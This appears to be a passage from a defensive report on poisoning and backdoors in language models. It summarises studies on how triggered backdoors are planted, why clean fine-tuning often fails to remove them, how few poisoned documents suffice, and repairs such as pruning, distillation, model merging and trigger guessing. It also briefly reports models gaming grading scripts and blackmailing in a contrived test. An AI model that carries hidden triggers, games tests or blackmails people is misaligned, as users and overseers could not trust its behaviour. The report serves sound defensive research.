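If the company's 100 answers are each 500 tokens long, they total 50,000 tokens, a sixtieth of the advice dataset. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test a set this small, so we don't know how much of the benefit would remain. They also warn that their methods might not stop a model from learning to hack a reward when training encourages it.

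What a model learns from the same examples can depend on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how an assistant should behave, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. Models trained on different documents adopted different values. A developer might therefore train a model on a written explanation of the principles behind the demonstrations before collecting more of them.

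### When clean examples strengthen the poison

In the studies described so far, adding clean examples helped or, at worst, did too little. But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which poisoned data that had little effect alone produced a backdoor when diluted with clean data.

Their test of misalignment used inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). The model should then associate the behaviour with the request and not show it when the request is absent.

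Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmless tasks in which the assistant games the stated criterion for success. Each poisoned example had a special prompt saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were the original model's answers to other tasks of the same kind, with a normal prompt. Every training set had 970 examples. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to general questions.

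| Training data | With the special prompt | With the normal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100% poisoned | 6.7% | close to the untrained rate |
| 20% poisoned, 80% clean | 15.7% | 4.5% |

The untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time with the special prompt. Replacing 776 of the 970 poisoned examples with clean ones therefore more than doubled the misalignment rate under that prompt. Nothing changed under the normal prompt, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the problem. The rate also rose under a prompt that only resembled the special one, from 5.0% before training to 9.5%. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* attributes this kind of leakage to using the same instruction on every response, which leaves the model to infer where the bad behaviour should stop.

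The effect was much larger in a less worrying case. The researchers told a copy of the model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from another copy of itself through data that show no sign of them, an effect called subliminal learning. After fine-tuning on 5,000 of these lists, a student model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German.

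### Why the model blames the cue

Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing lists of numbers) and the cue (the name Michael) always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the trait. Let u be the part of the trait that the model attributes to the task and v the part that it attributes to the cue. In simplified form, training chooses u and v to minimize

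$$n_p(1-u-v)^2+(a+q\,n_c)\,u^2+c\,v^2$$

The first term fits the $n_p$ poisoned examples, in which the task and the cue together should account for the whole trait. The second term covers the $n_c$ clean examples, which have the task but not the trait. The value $q$ measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent training's tendency to stay near the original model. The task affects the whole format of the prompt and response, while the cue is a single name. Linking the trait to the task therefore takes a much smaller change to the model than linking it to the cue, so $a$ is much smaller than $c$.

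Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$(a+q\,n_c)\,u=c\,v=n_p(1-u-v)$$

and solving for v gives

$$v=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

In ordinary conversation, the cue may appear but the number task does not, so v is the strength of the backdoor. The table uses 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1, with a = 50 and c = 1,500, the values Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration.

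| Clean examples | Attributed to the task (u) | Attributed to the cue (v) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

When trained on poisoned data alone, the model links nearly all of the trait to the task of writing lists of numbers. This is harmless in conversation, where users don't ask for such lists. The clean examples include the task without the trait, so the model can link the trait only to the cue.

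The formula also accounts for several conditions the researchers found. When they removed the names from the number lists, the German disappeared in all nine settings, including some where the rate had been above 90%. A minimum amount of poison was also necessary, about 500 poisoned lists alongside 100,000 clean ones for the Qwen model.

Clean data had the strongest effect when it closely matched the poisoned task. In the misalignment experiment, the misalignment rate under the special prompt was 6.7% with no clean data, 6.0% with school mathematics, 9.7% with general instructions and 15.7% with the model's own answers to similar tasks. In the German experiment, general instructions alone produced no backdoor.

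But the regression doesn't explain why a small Gemma model learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data, or why the choice of training algorithm mattered. The researchers fine-tuned two language models, of about four and eight billion parameters, on data they had constructed, and saw the same effect in a tiny image classifier. In the misalignment experiment, they reported each run at the point where misalignment under the special prompt was highest. It is unknown whether the effect occurs in larger models or with ordinary training data.

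### Choosing trusted examples when there may be a cue

These results complicate the advice to choose trusted examples close to the harmful task. Corrections of wrong divisors protected against false agreement about divisors, while corrections about capital cities did not. But when the poisoned examples contain a cue, close examples without the cue also strengthen the backdoor most. The company can't avoid this simply by leaving out its 100 checked answers, because the honest part of the untrusted set provides the same contrast.

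Trusted examples that contain the cue should help. Suppose the company adds m ordinary conversations with Michael, all with normal answers in English. In the regression, this replaces c with c + m. With 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, adding 100 conversations lowers v only from 0.76 to 0.75. Adding 5,000 lowers it to 0.42, and adding 50,000 lowers it to 0.08. Clarke and colleagues did not test this remedy, and a real model may learn faster from a few examples than the regression does. But the calculation suggests that a small trusted set could be too weak even if the company knew the cue, and it would not know an attacker's hidden phrase.

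The company can more easily remove cues that come from the source of the data. If all the supplier's medical answers begin with the same greeting, or its prompts use a template that no other data share, that feature can unintentionally act as the cue. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing such features before mixing data from different sources, though they have not tested this either. The 100 checked answers should then have the same format as the rest of the data.

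Discarding examples that look harmful may also help less than correcting them. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits that a Gemini model had acquired during supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about dates and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. For both traits, they found small sets of prompts where replacing the answers with another model's removed the trait, but dropping the prompts did not. The regression suggests one possible reason. A new answer pairs any cue in the prompt with good behaviour, while dropping the prompt removes only one example, so what the model learns about the cue depends on the rest of the data. If the company's experts find 100 dangerous medical answers, they should therefore consider correcting them and keeping the corrected examples in the training set.

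A safety check on the supplier's data also has to use the mixture that the company will train on. A test model fine-tuned on the 5,400 medical answers alone could show no general misalignment, but the same answers could still produce a backdoor once the company adds its other data. The test prompts should include the supplier's templates and phrases, since the misbehaviour may appear only with them.

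## Removing planted behaviour with clean data

Suppose the company learns that its supplier was malicious only after the assistant is finished. Filtering the data would mean retraining the model. The company could instead train the assistant further on its 100 checked answers, but none of the prompts for those answers contains the attacker's phrase.

### Why clean examples miss a backdoor

A model with two weights shows the difficulty. Let x₁, between 0 and 1, measure how well the attacker's product suits a question, and let x₂ be 1 if the question contains the attacker's phrase and 0 otherwise. The assistant gives the product a score of

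$$s=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

and recommends it if s is above 0.7. The right score is y = x₁, so the right weights are 1 and 0. The attacker has planted a w₂ of 1, so the phrase always produces a recommendation. If training minimizes the squared error ½(s − y)², the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1}=(s-y)\,x_1,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2}=(s-y)\,x_2$$

In every clean example x₂ is 0, so the gradient for w₂ is also 0. The planted weight stays at 1 however many clean examples the company uses. The loss on those examples is the same with or without the backdoor, so a falling loss is not evidence that the backdoor is gone.

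Examples that contain the phrase remove the planted behaviour quickly. If w₁ is already right, the error on such an example equals w₂. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies w₂ by 0.9, so w₂ falls below 1% of its planted value after 44 steps.

In real networks, though, the parts that detect the phrase also respond a little to other text. Suppose ordinary questions give x₂ a value of 0.01 or −0.01 at random. The average gradient for w₂ is 0.0001 times w₂, so w₂ takes about 460,000 steps to reach the same 1%. Weight decay, a common practice that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, also helps, because clean examples restore only w₁. Clean training can therefore gradually remove a backdoor, but mostly as a side effect.

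### Pruning and distillation

Inactivity on clean examples hides a backdoor from the gradient, but a defender can also use it to find the backdoor. Fine-Pruning (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) runs the model on clean examples, removes the units that hardly respond to any of them, and fine-tunes the rest. In the two-weight model, the defender would notice that x₂ is 0 on every clean example and delete it.

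Removing units that are inactive on a small clean set is risky, because useful units can be inactive too. If a unit activates on only 1% of ordinary questions, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 random questions activates it. The company might then remove its assistant's ability to use Icelandic along with the backdoor.

An attacker can also avoid inactive units. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) found that clean images barely activate the channels, or units, behind conventional backdoors in an image classifier. It also describes a backdoor in channels that clean images activate about as much as any others, so looking for inactive channels no longer reveals it. A new model trained to copy the backdoored one on clean images inherited the backdoor.

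Neural Attention Distillation, which Li, Lyu and colleagues published in 2021, starts by fine-tuning a copy of the backdoored model on clean examples. It then trains the original to match both the copy's internal activity and the right answers. This constrains the model more than training on the answers alone, but the copy still has any part of the backdoor that fine-tuning failed to remove.

### Diluting a backdoor with a clean model

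Another approach changes the planted weights without needing a gradient for them. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) considers a user who sends a base model and training data to an outside firm and gets back a model that may have a backdoor. The user still has the base model and the data, but can train on only a small part of the data.

The user fine-tunes the base model on about 10% of the data, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights. The user then merges this clean model with the suspect one. If θ_c and θ_b are the clean and backdoored weights and φ is the angle between them, the merged weights are

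$$\theta=\frac{\sin((1-t)\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\,\theta_b+\frac{\sin(t\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\,\theta_c$$

where t sets the clean model's share. For a small angle this is close to the weighted average (1 − t)θ_b + tθ_c.

In the two-weight model, the backdoored weights are (1, 1) and the clean ones are (1, 0), so averaging them equally gives (1, 0.5). Part of the planted weight remains, but a question that contains the phrase and has nothing to do with the product now scores only 0.5, below the 0.7 needed for a recommendation.

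Lethe also picks out keywords in the prompt and adds their definitions from WordNet, a lexical database, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. In one test with Llama-2, merging alone lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 12.9%, and adding the definitions lowered it further to 3.1%.

Chen and colleagues compared Lethe with the older repairs on several language models. The table shows their results for Llama-2 7B on sorting tweets by emotion. For this task, Lethe used 1,600 clean examples, or 10% of the data, and fine-pruning also used 10%. All figures except clean accuracy are the percentage of triggered inputs on which the attack succeeded.

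| Backdoor | Clean accuracy before repair | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Distillation | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several triggers needed together (CBA) | 91.3 | 100 | 100 | 14.0 | 17.1 | 3.1 |
| Edited weights (BadEdit) | 73.5 | 100 | 8.7 | 38.1 | 37.9 | 5.2 |
| Edited weights (ROME) | 70.9 | 99.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 | 41.3 | 3.6 |
| Edited weights (MEMIT) | 76.0 | 100 | 3.8 | 26.2 | 47.5 | 4.2 |
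| Altered early layers (LWP) | 87.4 | 76.1 | 0.3 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 2.0 |

Plain fine-tuning largely removed four of the five backdoors but had no effect on the fifth, CBA. This may be because the other four attacks had also damaged the model's ordinary performance, so clean examples produced large errors, and correcting those errors probably disturbed the backdoor. CBA left clean accuracy at 91.3%, so fine-tuning had little to correct. A backdoor that doesn't reduce clean accuracy may therefore be the hardest to remove this way.

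Lethe was the most consistent of the methods, but it also left some backdoors partly working. When the trigger was a combination of topics spread over a conversation, Lethe lowered the attack's success rate on a DeepSeek model from 75% to 16%. An attacker who anticipated the merging could subtract a clean model's weights from the backdoored model's in advance. After repair, that attack still succeeded 15.3% of the time according to the paper's table, or 8.6% according to its text.

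The 1,600 clean examples are 16 times as many as the company has. However, Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5 write 1,600 substitutes from five hand-picked examples. With these, the CBA attack succeeded 6.7% of the time instead of 3.1%, and clean accuracy was 86.2% instead of 92.9%. A few trusted examples can therefore help a lot if the company also has a trusted model to generate more from them. The company could try the repair without being sure there is a backdoor, since Lethe changed the accuracy of models without one by less than a percentage point.

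Merging relies on the base model being clean. If the backdoor was already in the base model, the clean copy probably has it too, so averaging the two models probably won't remove it.

Other kinds of model have been harder to repair. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) used 27,500 clean examples to fine-tune a model that finds documents for a search agent. After 5 to 30 passes through the examples, with or without first removing 30% of the model's weights, the agent still scored 23 to 30 points lower on questions with the trigger than on those without it.

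*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tested clean fine-tuning on a robot controller. The attack's success rate fell from 86.4% to 77.4% after 1,000 steps and to 73.4% after 5,000. Meanwhile, success on ordinary tasks fell from 95.2% to 90.2%. Slightly blurring the camera images, which requires no clean examples, lowered the attack's success rate to 72.6%.

### Why more clean data may not dilute the poison

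Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a planted behaviour fades when the training data contain enough clean text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, but 100 were too few for any of them. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. The backdoor still worked about equally well.

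Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made it comply with harmful requests, and varied the size of the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. According to the curve they fitted, this hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success only from about 30 to 34. They caution that other curves could fit as well. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour.

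The absolute number can matter because ordinary clean examples don't contradict the backdoor. In the regression from the previous section, if the clean and poisoned examples share no special task, the backdoor's strength v depends only on the number of poisoned examples n_p and the pull c towards the original model. Training minimizes

$$n_p(1-v)^2+c\,v^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad v=\frac{n_p}{n_p+c}$$

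The number of clean examples, n_c, doesn't appear because none of them contains the trigger. (In the German experiment, where they did share a task, clean examples even strengthened the backdoor.)

Now suppose the attacker wants to change the model's behaviour on all inputs, without a trigger. Every clean example then shows the model behaving normally in the same circumstances. If b is the strength of the change, training minimizes

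$$n_p(1-b)^2+(n_c+c)\,b^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad b=\frac{n_p}{n_p+n_c+c}$$

With n_p = 250 and c = 50, v is 0.83 regardless of the amount of clean data, while b falls from 0.19 with 1,000 clean examples to 0.0025 with 100,000. When c is small, b is approximately the poisoned share of the data.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) observed this dependence on the share of poisoned examples in *Phantom Transfer*. They trained Gemma-3 on innocent-looking answers from a model with a hidden fondness for Catholicism, then asked Gemma-3 about its favourites. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had the same effect as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. In the regression, b is about 0.40 for both.

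The corrupted share of the training text also matters for general damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a larger part of the text and found that the models' loss of quality in predicting clean text grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share. Collecting more clean data should therefore help the company against a general bias, such as some users' preference for flattery, but much less against a rare phrase.

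### What later training removes

Souly and colleagues also kept training poisoned models on clean data. In Pythia 6.9B, the planted behaviour was to switch from English to German after the trigger, and further clean pretraining weakened it slowly. In one run, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each drop of the same size took several times as much training as the one before.

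How long the backdoor lasted also depended on how the poisoned examples were spread through training. Three arrangements produced nearly perfect backdoors, which then faded at different speeds. In the run with the logarithmic decline, the model soon stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which made the backdoor harder to find even as it weakened.

When all the poisoned examples came at the start, fine-tuning Llama on clean data eventually cut the success rate of the harmful-request backdoor to nearly zero. This took 100,000 clean examples, a thousand times as many as the company has.

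Examples that directly oppose the planted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues simulated safety training with German questions answered in English. In GPT-3.5-turbo, about 100 examples cut the German backdoor's success rate to below 30%, though not to zero. In Pythia, 2,000 examples brought the rate close to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow ordinary instructions.

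The paper does not say that these questions contained the trigger, and they may have worked without it. Add a constant b to the score in the two-weight model, so that

$$s=b+w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

If training lowers b from 0 to −1, this cancels the planted w₂ of 1 but leaves w₂ itself unchanged. A question with the phrase then gets the right score, x₁. But a question without the phrase scores x₁ − 1, which is never above 0, so the assistant no longer recommends the product even to people it would suit. Suppressing a behaviour everywhere is therefore a good repair when the behaviour is always unwanted, such as helping with a crime, but a poor one when it is sometimes right, such as answering in German.

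It is uncertain how well safety training removes backdoors from stronger models. Souly and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which backdoors in Claude models survived safety training, especially in larger models that reasoned in private before answering. Their own GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor came from fine-tuning that probably changed relatively few weights, which may have made the backdoor easier to remove.

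*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors planted during pretraining could survive a full sequence of clean supervised, preference and reinforcement training. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning on clean data could strengthen a dormant backdoor whose behaviour earned extra reward, although a more weakly planted one stayed dormant.

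If the company builds on someone else's model, it can't rely on its own clean training to remove planted behaviour. It should also test the assistant again after reinforcement learning, because a backdoor that was too weak to show up before may have become strong.

### What a defender gains by guessing the trigger

If the company guesses the trigger phrase correctly, it can get the gradient that its clean examples lack. It can insert the phrase into its 100 checked prompts and keep the same good answers, as long as the phrase doesn't change what a good answer would be. The resulting 100 examples directly contradict the backdoor without requiring more expert time. This repair lowers w₂ instead of b, so the assistant can still recommend the product where it fits.

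Guessing the trigger also exposes the backdoor. Suppose the company has a list of 1,000 suspicious phrases that includes the trigger, and the trigger works 90% of the time. Trying each phrase in three prompts gives a 99.9% chance of activating the backdoor at least once. That takes only 3,000 answers, which a program can search if the company knows which product to look for. Otherwise, someone would have to compare answers with and without each phrase and judge whether the differences are suspicious.

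The guess usually has to be nearly exact. In most of the tests by Souly and colleagues, poisoned models behaved normally when the prompt contained a phrase that resembled the trigger but didn't match it. A near miss leaves x₂ at or close to 0, so the test finds nothing and training on that phrase hardly changes w₂. The company can try every template and greeting its supplier used, but if the trigger is an arbitrary phrase of several words, there are far too many possibilities to try.

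A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train it away, hoping the attacker's backdoor disappears with it. *Backdoor in the Loop* tested this on the search model. In one version, the model learned the defender's backdoor perfectly and then lost it completely, but this did not repair the damage from the attacker's trigger, and performance on clean questions sometimes got worse.
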